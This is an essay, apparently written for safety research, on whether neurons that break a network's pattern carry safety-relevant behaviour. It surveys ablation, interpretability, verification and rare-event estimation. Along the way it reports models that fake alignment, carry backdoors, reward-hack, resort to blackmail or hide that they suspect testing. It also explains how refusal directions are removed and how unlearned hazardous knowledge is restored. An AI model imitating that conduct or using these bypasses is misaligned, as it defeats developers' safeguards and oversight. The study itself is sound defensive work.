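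Of 81 parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected parts whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsehood. The linear relationship holds only for activations in the natural range.

Removing parts of a network one at a time can underestimate their importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore measures the effect of removing each part once with the main parts present and once with them already gone. Removing a backup has a much larger effect when the main parts are gone.

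### Why both results hold

A neuron's average effect depends roughly on three things:

average effect ≈ how often it acts × size of the change when it acts × share that other parts don't replace.

How much removing one neuron changes the output depends on the neuron's activation, its outgoing weights and how later layers use its output. Suppose three neurons can each shift a logit by 3. The first acts on every input and has no substitute, so removing it has an average effect of 3. The second also acts on every input, but other neurons replace 95% of its effect, which leaves 0.15. The third has no substitute but acts on only one input in 100,000, so its average is 0.00003. Removing the third neuron would look harmless in an ablation test on ordinary text, although on the inputs where it acts, its effect is 20 times as large as the second's.

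How often a neuron fires can understate its influence. A massive activation may occur at only one token in a text, but nearly every later token attends to that token, so the neuron that produces it affects almost the whole text.

The famous outliers are easy to find because they appear on nearly every input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested seven models and found that over 98% of the tokens in each vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first. Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages, and the same nine weights were among those producing the largest spikes every time. Yu and colleagues needed only one prompt to locate a super weight. Samples this small would usually miss a neuron that is rarely active.

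Super weights show that a single weight can be essential, but they don't show that a rarely active exception would be as powerful or as easy to notice. Most single ablations have weak effects, but that doesn't rule out a powerful exception, because those experiments also used ordinary text.

### Departure and effect

In the grid below, "departure" means a difference from the rest of a group or from the usual size of values in the model. The definition is loose because researchers haven't fitted exact templates to most language-model neurons.

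One cell has no clear example. The nearest candidate, the small second wave in the modular-addition networks, is part of the common pattern. The copying neuron 6134 has a large effect, but Shilov and colleagues, who measured what happens without it, did not measure how far its weights differ from those of its group. The gap may also exist because researchers usually start their search with the most extreme values.

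| | Small effect on behaviour | Large effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Small departure** | One of the six "an" neurons: the other five make up for its loss (Shilov and colleagues) | No clear example of a single neuron |
| **Large departure** | Massive activations in OPT-6.7B: perplexity stays at 10.99 without them (Owen and colleagues) | The super weight in Llama-7B: perplexity rises from 5.67 to 1,211 without it (Yu and colleagues) |

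## Does safety-relevant behaviour hide where the pattern breaks?

Nobody knows yet whether exceptional neurons are more dangerous than ordinary ones. Indirect evidence suggests that harmful behaviour mostly uses ordinary parts of a network, although safeguards that developers add later can depend on a few unusual neurons.

The disputed claim is about rates. Call a neuron safety-relevant if changing it would change whether a model does something harmful, refuses to do it or conceals it. The claim is that exceptional neurons are relevant more often than others:

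P(relevant | exceptional) > P(relevant | ordinary).

Safety-relevant behaviour could hide where the pattern breaks even if most exceptional neurons were harmless. Finding one dangerous exception wouldn't prove that it does, because some ordinary neurons might be dangerous too.

### The aim of listing every feature

Exceptions are a worry partly because of what people want interpretability to achieve. In *Interpretability*, a prompt for a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah divided possible safety failures into known and unknown ones. Developers can test for problems they know about. For problems nobody has anticipated, Olah hoped that auditors could translate a network into algorithms people can understand and notice the problems there.

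*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes a way to become confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Testing can't establish this, because nobody can try every possible input. But a model has a limited number of features, so researchers could in principle list them, check each one and conclude that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. If every feature had its own neuron, they could do this by checking each neuron.

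One gap is enough to defeat that conclusion. A researcher who has checked 999,900 neurons out of a million has covered 99.99% of them, but a dangerous circuit could depend on the other 100. Even Cammarata's optimistic estimate leaves 2–4% of neuron poles unexplained, which is far from a guarantee. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) points out that machine learning normally deals with average results on a known range of inputs, whereas safety researchers worry about the worst case outside that range. Olah calls the plan vague and highly speculative.

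The same essay describes families of features as one of the biggest hopes for understanding large models. A database with many entries can still be understandable if the entries have a structure, and Olah hopes the same is true of features. But the two hopes are in tension, because a harmless template doesn't show that a whole family is harmless unless every member follows it, and researchers use templates to avoid checking every member.

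Olah also suggests that a detailed theory is valuable when it predicts where a coarser one fails. The ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and a theory of molecules can explain why. A good theory of neurons should likewise help us predict which members of a family will be exceptions.

Some researchers doubt that a complete list of features is possible. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the plan to check every feature depends on a strong assumption about how much of a network's behaviour features explain. According to the essay, weaker versions of this assumption are probably true, but the strong versions probably aren't. If that is right, someone could check every feature on the list and still miss part of the computation.

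Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its main focus, which used to be a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team now focuses on detecting such behaviour and tracing its causes, neither of which requires a complete list of features.

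The argument for a complete list is not evidence that exceptional neurons are especially dangerous. A list that omitted them would have a gap even if they were only as likely as other neurons to be relevant to safety.

### Behaviour that tests rarely trigger

A better argument for a difference in rates comes from how developers test models. They test the inputs they can think of and try to remove any harmful behaviour they see, so the harmful behaviour that survives will tend to be the kind those inputs seldom trigger. Like the extra weight in the invented family of sixteen neurons, it barely affects averages, so a template fitted to typical behaviour could easily miss it.

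Barez and colleagues worry that a model could hide unsafe behaviour deliberately. They argue that the usual safety measures, which judge a model by its behaviour, are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. They warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly".

People can also hide behaviour in a model on purpose. One way is to add a backdoor, a behaviour that stays off until a particular trigger appears in the input. Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) is about giving AI agents backdoors by reprogramming dormant neurons.

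But a rare behaviour doesn't need an exceptional neuron. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply only when three ordinary neurons fire together, one for a subject, one for a language and one for a date. If each fires independently on one text in 100, all three will fire on one text in a million. Even if a template described each neuron perfectly, we would not expect the reply. Rare triggers are therefore a good reason to distrust averages, but only a weak reason to think the danger lies in neurons that break a pattern.

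### Harmful behaviour from ordinary machinery

The main counterargument is that harmful behaviour is often too broad to depend on a few odd neurons. Refusal is a good example. Researchers can steer a model by adding or subtracting a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the numbers in the model's running total. Removing a single direction can make a chat model agree to almost any task. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that somebody has done this. One direction would be unlikely to have such a wide effect if each kind of refusal depended on its own exceptional neuron.

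Harmful behaviour can spread just as widely. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who finetuned models (trained them further) on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code. The models became broadly misaligned, which is called emergent misalignment. In a more benign case, models finetuned on outdated bird names sometimes behaved as if it were the 19th century.

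One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, and narrow finetuning then makes it act more like one of them. If so, a model that starts misbehaving is using the same mechanisms it uses to write dialogue for a villain.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* looked for this machinery in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study steered the model with each feature at different strengths and measured how far the probability moved towards the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as keeping the $500 in a lost wallet. For a smaller set of features, the model also wrote free answers, which another model graded for alignment and coherence. Steering changes the feature directly, so this tests whether the feature causes the behaviour. But persona features are not always a sign of harm,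 because many features related to misalignment also grow stronger after finetuning on good medical advice, though they tend to grow more after bad advice.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that unwanted traits can also be hard to trace to particular training examples. They studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on responses written by another model, the "teacher". The trained model sometimes got confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Replacing the responses to some small sets of prompts with a different teacher's responses removed both traits, but deleting those prompts did not. The traits seem to have come from the teacher's influence across the data rather than from a few bad examples. This fits the idea of a broad persona, though a trait with many sources in the data could still end up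 in only a few neurons.

Other safety-relevant states are visible in a model's activations as a whole, and two teams have detected them without first having to find an exceptional neuron. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating on the task. The researchers could detect this signal with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

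I think this is good evidence that safety-relevant behaviour often has a common pathway, but weaker evidence about the neurons that feed it. A refusal direction could get most of its strength from ten exceptional neurons or from ten thousand ordinary ones, and steering along it would have the same effect in both cases.

Backdoors may not share a pathway. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They started with a direction based on six questions that Anthropic had used to detect hidden behaviour, but it worked no better than random directions. No single intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. These results suggest that refusal is a poor guide to how deliberately hidden behaviour works.

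### Are most deviations just noise?

A second objection is that most departures from a template are probably chance variation from training and don't do anything. If a researcher labels the 1% of neurons that depart most as exceptional, a model with a million neurons will have 10,000 exceptions even if every departure is noise. A fixed threshold of three standard deviations from the average would still label about 2,700 of the million neurons as exceptional if the departures followed a bell curve.

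Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, provide some evidence against dismissing oddities as noise. They studied features that overlap in ways that make no obvious sense to people, and found the same overlaps in models with different architectures and training. The overlaps also affected the models' behaviour. Random accidents of training would not recur like this. But an overlap that many models share is arguably a pattern we don't yet understand, whereas a neuron that departs from its family in one model might not recur anywhere else. The result shows that strange-looking structure can matter, but it doesn't show that most exceptional neurons matter.

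### Hidden behaviours in finetuned models

Shone and Dunlap came closer to testing the claim, because they studied individual neurons in models with known hidden behaviours. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. In effect, the old neuron is a template for the new one, and the residual is whatever finetuning changed:

rᵢ = wᵢ(after) − wᵢ(before).

They used "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a problem in order to study it. Some had backdoors, some had emergent misalignment, and others had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait.

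新智元's Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) gives the design and results of a blind audit that was part of the work. The auditor, an AI model called Claude Opus 5.5, examined 68 adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights, without knowing what each adapter's training had involved. Fifty-eight contained a hidden behaviour, such as repeating a false fact, exploiting flaws in a scoring system or making assumptions about the user's gender, and the other ten were clean. The auditor examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, for a total of 174 audits per set.

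| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main directions of change | 61% |
| Outputs and steering, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

The auditor did better with neuron readings on 31 of the 68 adapters and worse on one. One model had learned to bring up a particular subject only in a certain future year. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. With neuron readings, the auditor still identified it all three times. Comparing neurons with their earlier versions can therefore expose behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

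Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining, so the evidence above may not support the view that danger lies in exceptions as strongly as it seems to. A neuron that already represented a subject might start to fire in new circumstances. It would be exceptional compared with its earlier self but could look normal beside the rest of its family, so somebody who had only the finished model might see nothing unusual about it.

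Shone and Dunlap's other experiments also suggest that ordinary neurons are useful for safety. Neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's outgoing weights to the running total steered a model about as well as trained methods did. However, Shone and Dunlap chose these neurons based on the text that activated each one, its description and the concepts it contributed. This method favours neurons with a recognisable function, so it would tend to miss exceptional ones.

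The audit results may not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. Narrow finetuning leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on random text, which makes planted behaviour easier to find than behaviour that emerges gradually from varied training. Behaviour planted with adapters may be especially easy to find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* cites a finding that LoRA, the method used for these adapters, adds strong directions almost at right angles to the original weights, while ordinary finetuning keeps the weights' overall structure similar. This doesn't contradict Shone and Dunlap, because a new direction in the weights could make an existing neuron respond to a different trigger.

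The table's percentages also exclude the clean adapters, so they don't show how often the auditor would raise a false alarm. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers as well, though as judge it had a description of each adapter's training.

### What unlearning leaves behind

Shone and Dunlap's results on unlearning are more favourable to the exceptions view. Unlearning is further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Models normally answer with the letter A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% this way, no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

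The models still had the knowledge, but training had hidden it in one of two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful in the ordinary test worked this way. Other models seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it near the output. Training had increased the activations of some neurons that fire on all text by a factor of 3 to 50, and by several hundred with one method.

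These mechanisms were narrow. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. Two unlearning methods had pushed the models' internal signal in a consistent direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

Other studies also found that unlearning often hides knowledge rather than erasing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) measured how much each neuron helped or hindered a model in producing the target knowledge. The help remained after unlearning, although erasure should have reduced it, and the hindrance grew. The training had apparently created new neurons to suppress what the old ones still supported. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from behaviour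 alone. Models that seemed in standard tests to have forgotten something could still reveal it when researchers changed the questions.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) also provide earlier evidence. According to 新智元, they retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first set. Accuracy on the tested facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

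A handful of neurons that depart sharply from their former behaviour can determine whether a model gives hazardous answers. In this case, those neurons are the safeguard, while the hazardous knowledge is in the ordinary neurons. An explanation that left out the exceptions would lead us to think that the knowledge was gone.

Knowledge in general seems to be spread over many neurons. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap tried to make a model lose 18 ordinary facts. 新智元 reports that for 15 of them, this took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. When they interfered with the neurons that helped the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges, another Latin American author, instead of García Márquez. Dangerous and harmless facts can also share neurons. For example, the password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel share the "John" neuron, which doesn't break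 any pattern.

The suppressing neurons are also much easier to notice than the exceptional neuron in the invented family of sixteen, because an activation 50 times its usual size stands out on ordinary text and a rare extra connection does not.

### How much would it help to check the exceptions?

Even if exceptional neurons are much more likely to be relevant, nearly all of them could be harmless. Suppose that a model has a million neurons, of which 10,000 are exceptional. Ten neurons in the whole model are safety-relevant, and eight of those are among the exceptions. (All of these numbers are invented.)

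| | Exceptional neurons | Ordinary neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Safety-relevant | 8 | 2 |
| Rate | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 495,000 |

The rate among exceptions is about 400 times as high (495,000 / 1,250 = 396). But a randomly chosen exceptional neuron still has only a 0.08% chance of being safety-relevant, so treating an unusual neuron as evidence that a model is dangerous would be a serious mistake.

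The difference still helps a lot in deciding where to look. If examining a neuron takes ten minutes, one person could examine all the exceptions in about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year, and would find eight of the ten relevant neurons. Examining the whole model would take them about a century. If they spent the year on 10,000 randomly chosen neurons instead, they would probably find no relevant ones, since the expected number is 0.1.

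Starting with the exceptions also reduces false alarms. For example, an automatic test might misclassify 1% of both relevant and irrelevant neurons. It would flag about 10,000 irrelevant neurons and ten relevant ones if applied to the whole model, so about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. It would flag about 100 irrelevant neurons and eight relevant ones if applied only to the exceptions, or about one real alarm in 14.

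However, we would have missed the two relevant neurons among the ordinary ones. Finding eight out of ten is a great result for someone who wants to reduce risk, but it does not support the kind of claim Elhage and colleagues wanted to make, that a model will never do a certain thing.

The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Suppose that, in the example, only one of the ten relevant neurons is exceptional and the other nine are ordinary. Then 1 in 10,000 exceptional neurons is relevant, compared with 1 in 110,000 ordinary ones, so exceptional neurons are still 11 times as likely to be relevant. They could therefore deserve extra attention even if harmful behaviour depends mostly on ordinary neurons.

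### Which observations would settle it?

Nobody seems to have measured these rates in a real model. Researchers would need a template that fits most neurons, a score for how far each neuron departs from it, and a separate test of whether the neuron affects harmful behaviour. They would then compare exceptional neurons with ordinary ones in the same layer that fire about as often. Without that control, a few neurons with huge activations could distort the result, because removing them damages everything the model does.

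A more direct test would be to make the exceptional neurons behave exactly as their templates predict, leave the others alone and run the model on inputs that trigger harmful behaviour. If that behaviour disappeared while the model's ordinary abilities survived, the exceptions view would gain a lot of support. If the behaviour continued, and changing the same number of well-chosen ordinary neurons stopped it, common machinery would be the better explanation.

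Training the same model several times would also help. Exceptions that are pure noise should appear in different places each time and have no consistent effect. If similar exceptions kept appearing and affected the same behaviour, they would be hard to dismiss as noise. But this test could miss a dangerous exception that arose by accident in only one model.

The *Neuron Persona Library* is the closest thing to a survey of every neuron. It records how the open model Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed on its own, once up and once down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus.

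These replies don't show what the neurons normally do. Each push was up to 1.25 times as large as the running total, the project used only one question, and another AI model sorted the replies without human checks. Claiming to be a virus is also strange rather than dangerous. But the project shows that testing every neuron in a model of this size is practical. Researchers could make a first estimate of the two rates by using questions about harmful behaviour and also scoring each neuron's departure from its template.

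## How can researchers keep the template and still find the exceptions?

Researchers can keep a template and still account for exceptions by listing the neurons that don't fit it and setting a limit on how far every other neuron can depart from it. There are several ways to find candidates for the list, and some work on large language models. Proving that the other neurons stay within the limit is harder, and the guarantees so far cover only small networks.

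### An explanation in three parts

In the notation used earlier, the weights of detector i are

wᵢ = gᵢt + eᵢ + dᵢ, where ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The term gᵢt is the template rotated to the detector's angle. The correction eᵢ is zero for every neuron that isn't on the list of exceptions. The remainder, dᵢ, has length at most ε.

For the invented family of sixteen neurons, the list has one entry: "neuron 16 also has a weight of 1 from the rare signal". The limit ε is 0.05. On any input x, tested or not, the leftover weights can change a neuron's response by at most 0.05 × ‖x‖, and the ReLU can't enlarge that change. Without the entry for neuron 16, ε would have to be 1, which would make the guarantee for the whole family twenty times weaker.

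Small errors can still add up. If a later neuron sums all sixteen activations with weights of 1, the total error on an input of length 1 could reach 16 × 0.05 = 0.8, nearly as much as the exception's own effect. If the errors were independent, they would typically add up to only about 0.2, but a proof has to allow for 0.8 unless there is an argument for why they cancel. The same difficulty arose in work on compact proofs.

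### When is an exception worth listing?

One answer comes from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation with the smallest total number of bits:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

Gauderis and colleagues apply this principle to neural networks. The first term measures an explanation's complexity, and the second measures the extra information needed to recover the model's real behaviour from it. Listing an exception increases the first term and reduces the second.

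Suppose that each of the sixteen neurons has 1,024 inputs. An entry in the list needs 4 bits to identify the neuron, 10 to identify the connection and, say, 8 to give the weight, which makes 22 bits. Without the entry, suppose we need 10 bits to correct the template's prediction each time the signal appears. If the signal has probability p and we want to describe N inputs, the entry is worth its cost when

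N × p × 10 > 22.

When p is 1 in 100,000, including the exception shortens the explanation only if N is above 220,000. With a test set of 100,000 inputs, including it would add 22 bits and we would expect it to save only 10, so the shortest explanation leaves it out.

We can change this by multiplying each correction by a number h that represents how harmful the error is. If h is 1,000, the expected saving on 100,000 inputs rises from 10 to 10,000. However, somebody has to judge the harm before knowing what the neuron does. We also need to estimate p rather than just count errors, because if the signal never appears in the test set, the count is zero and multiplying it by h still gives zero.

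If we describe the network's weights instead of its behaviour, we have to include the extra weight even if the network rarely uses it. But we also have to include large weights whose inputs are never active.

Gauderis and colleagues set a tolerance for error instead of adding the two lengths together. They warn that a short description isn't necessarily easy for a person to understand, and that splitting a model into simpler parts leaves more connections between the parts to describe. A list of 10,000 exceptions could be just as hard to use. Their proposal is theoretical, and they leave efficient ways of measuring both quantities to future work.

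### Ranking neurons by their weights

The cheapest way to find candidates is to subtract the template from each neuron's weights and look for large residuals. If we fit the template using medians instead of averages, one odd neuron can't distort it much. We can then score each neuron by its most important residual weight:

score(i) = largest value over j of |rᵢⱼ| × (highest value that input j can take).

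With 1,024 inputs, the noise in a regular neuron of the invented family is about 0.0016 per weight. The extra weight of 1 is 640 times as large, so the exceptional neuron ranks first, although it came last when we ranked neurons by their average error. The calculation needs only one pass through the weights and no test inputs.

But it does need a family of neurons and a rule for predicting one member's weights from another's, which most language-model neurons don't have. Shone and Dunlap avoided this requirement by comparing each neuron with its own earlier version. That works for large models, but it can't detect anything unusual that was there before finetuning.

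The ranking can also miss a departure made up of many small weights, because no single weight stands out. Suppose a neuron's 1,024 residual weights all have the ordinary size of 0.0016 but share the same sign. An input that sets all 1,024 signals to 1 would shift the neuron's response by about 1.6, compared with about 0.05 if the signs were random.

### Replacing one neuron at a time

A large residual may have no effect on what the network does. To find out, we can replace one neuron's activation with the template's prediction, let the rest of the network run normally and see how the output changes. The score should be the worst change, not the average:

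worst change(i) = largest value over inputs x of |F(x) − Fᵢ(x)|,

where F is the normal output and Fᵢ is the output with neuron i replaced. If the exceptional neuron feeds the output directly with a weight of 1, its average change is about 0.00001 and its worst change is 1.

This is a variant of activation patching, in which researchers copy a component's activation from one run of the network into another. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that the choice of prompts and output measure can change which components look important in such tests. A good template should at least keep the network out of unnatural states, because its prediction is close to the real activation on most inputs.

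The test takes a lot of compute. Testing sixteen neurons on 100,000 inputs requires 1.6 million runs, and testing a million neurons would require 100 billion. A quick estimate like the one in Arora and colleagues' search for circuits can narrow down which neurons to test.

The worst change we find also depends on which inputs we try. A random sample of 100,000 has a 63% chance of including the rare signal at least once, while a sample of 10,000 has only a 10% chance. Even if the signal appears, other neurons may make up for the one we replaced, as they did in the group of "an" neurons. It is therefore worth replacing groups as well.

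Tigges and colleagues used simulated activations to do something similar in a large language model. Their experiment would be more useful for finding exceptions if it reported the worst cases for each neuron, not just an overall score.

### Searching for the worst input

Instead of waiting for a rare signal to turn up, we can search for inputs on which a neuron and its template disagree:

gap(x) = |real activation − template's prediction|.

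For a picture, we calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the gap, adjust the picture to increase the gap, and repeat. Words can't change gradually, but Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method developed to get around chatbots' safety training, uses the same kind of calculation to suggest replacement words.

The search can find an exception even when its signal is rare. As long as the exceptional neuron is active, increasing the signal widens the gap, even if the starting picture didn't contain the signal. Before the ReLU, we don't need to search, because the input of a given length that produces the largest gap is the one that points in the same direction as the residual weights.

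A search can fail when the gap depends on several conditions at once. If the gap stays at zero until three unusual features appear together, small changes to the input won't reveal where to look. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the extreme example of a model that computes the cryptographic function SHA-256. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, although such inputs may well exist. They also note that training a model to resist one search method generally gives it little protection against another. An unsuccessful search is therefore only weak evidence that no gap exists.

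Sometimes a proof can replace the search. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes how to join a network and its simplified version into one larger network that outputs the difference between their outputs. We can then calculate limits on that difference for a whole set of inputs. If the limits are −0.1 and 0.1, no input in the set can make the two networks' outputs differ by more than 0.1.

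### Merging neurons with a guarantee

Engineers have developed related methods for proving that a network always obeys a safety rule. The proofs become much harder as networks grow, so they merge similar neurons and work with the smaller network.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, start with a rule such as "the output never exceeds c". They split each neuron into up to four copies, so that each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign and raising its activation can push the output in only one direction. They then merge copies of the same kind. For copies that raise the output and have positive outgoing weights, the merged neuron gets the largest of their incoming weights on each connection and the sum of their outgoing weights.

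The merged network's output is then at least as high as the original's on every input, so if it never exceeds c, neither does the original's. If it does exceed c on some input, the researchers try that input on the original network. When the original stays below c, the alarm was false, and they split off the neuron with the highest value of

|difference in an incoming weight| × |difference in activation|.

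In one of their examples, three neurons have incoming weights of (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), so the merged neuron has (4, −1). On the input (1, 0), the original activations are 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron's activation is 4. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the neuron with weights (1, −2) leaves the group.

The merged neuron is in effect a template, though it describes the worst case rather than a typical member, and each false alarm adds an exception. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives the example of a small network that outputs −6 on one input. The merged version outputs 6 on the same input, and splitting one merged neuron lowers this to 1. Someone trying to prove that the output never exceeds 2 would get a false alarm on this input before the split but not after it.

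Elboher and colleagues tested their method on 45 collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 hidden neurons. It was usually much faster than the same verification tool without merging. Merging as many neurons as possible at the start nearly always worked better than merging cautiously, even though it can cause more false alarms. In the runs that finished, the final networks averaged 268.8 neurons, including inputs and outputs, only 13% fewer than the original 310.

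The proof covers rare inputs too, but only for the rule and the range of inputs the engineers specified. A neuron could behave very strangely without breaking that rule.

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, bounds the error of the merged network directly. Neurons can share a group if their biases, and their total incoming weights from each group in the previous layer, differ by at most δ. For ReLU networks, an error of ε in one layer then becomes at most aε + b in the next, where

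a = (neurons in the previous layer) × (largest weight),
b = (groups in the previous layer × largest activation + 1) × δ.

With a small enough δ, the exceptional neuron's extra weight would put it in a group of its own, however rare the signal was. But the bound grows quickly with each layer. With 100 neurons in 10 groups, a largest weight of 0.1, a largest activation of 1 and δ = 0.01, a is 10 and b is 0.11. Starting from no error, the bound is 0.11 after one layer, 1.21 after two and 12.21 after three, which is too large to be useful.

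*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) merged neurons with similar activations on a chosen set of inputs. This worked especially well in wide networks. In a digit-recognition network with six layers of 1,000 neurons each, trained on handwritten digits, merging could remove 61.7% of the neurons with almost no loss of accuracy, compared with 5.7% when each layer had only 50 neurons.

However, their bound on the merging error covers only the chosen inputs. If none of those inputs contains the rare signal, the exceptional neuron looks exactly like an ordinary member of its family, and the method may merge it with the others.

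Ashok and colleagues also tried to transfer proofs from merged networks back to the original, which had 300 neurons per layer. They wanted to prove that small changes to a picture wouldn't change the answer. Without merging, they could prove this for 197 of 200 pictures in 48 minutes. After removing 14.7% of the neurons, they could prove it for 195 in 36 minutes. The number fell to 63 after they removed 18.1%, and to zero after 19.4%. They could still prove it for the smallest network itself on 196 pictures, but the error bounds had become too loose to transfer those proofs to the original.

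*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a merged network with intervals that bound how far it can deviate from the original. These intervals have the same role as the limit ε in a three-part explanation.

### How many clean tests are enough?

When a proof is out of reach, researchers have to rely on samples. If a failure has probability p on a random input, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p:

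p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. For a network that processes ten million pictures a day, bringing the limit down to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests.

We can record every neuron during the same tests, but the 95% chance of detection applies to each neuron separately. If a million neurons each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful response per test, 300,000 tests would miss the response in about 50,000 of them. We would need about 1.7 million tests for a 95% chance of detecting it in every neuron.

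These limits, like an average error, hold only if the test inputs resemble those in real use, so they don't apply when an attacker knows the trigger.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Researchers can sometimes do better with importance sampling, which means making the rare event common in the test and then correcting for its changed frequency. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure has weight p(x)/q(x).

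For example, suppose we add the rare signal to half of our test inputs instead of 1 in 100,000. We weight each input that contains it by 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If we run 1,000 tests and the network fails on all 500 inputs with the signal, the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.00002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. This estimate is correct after only 1,000 tests, but we had to know which signal to add.

Wu and Hilton tried to find suitable inputs automatically. They estimated how often a particular token would be the top prediction of language models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of artificial text. The true probabilities, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

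Two of the methods used importance sampling, relying on gradients to find words that made the token more likely. A third method recorded the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and split each one into two uncorrelated parts. Combining parts from different inputs turned about 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that produced the token. Importance sampling gave better estimates. All the methods beat ordinary sampling, though the simplest barely did.

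Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't have to find a failing input, because the search can be infeasible, as with SHA-256. But such a method can miss exceptions. If a neuron is silent on all 65,000 ordinary inputs, the recorded activations don't show what it does when it fires, and recombining them can't supply that information.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and reached the rare event in stages. If an event requires nine steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous step has happened, its overall probability is 1 in a billion, but each step is easy to measure. Their method repeatedly kept the activations closest to producing the token and made slightly altered copies of them. Its estimates tended to be less biased than those from recombined activations but were more scattered.

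The better method depended on how errors were penalised. Recombining activations tends to overestimate rare probabilities, so it scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily. Their scoring rule can also give rarer events more weight, much like the harm weighting in the description-length example. They don't regard the estimates as safety guarantees, partly because some of the altered activations may not correspond to any possible text.

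Other researchers have moved to larger models by studying a different source of rarity. A chatbot chooses words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. These researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often a rare answer appears. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, drew 1,000 answers for each prompt and reweighted them to correct for the steering.

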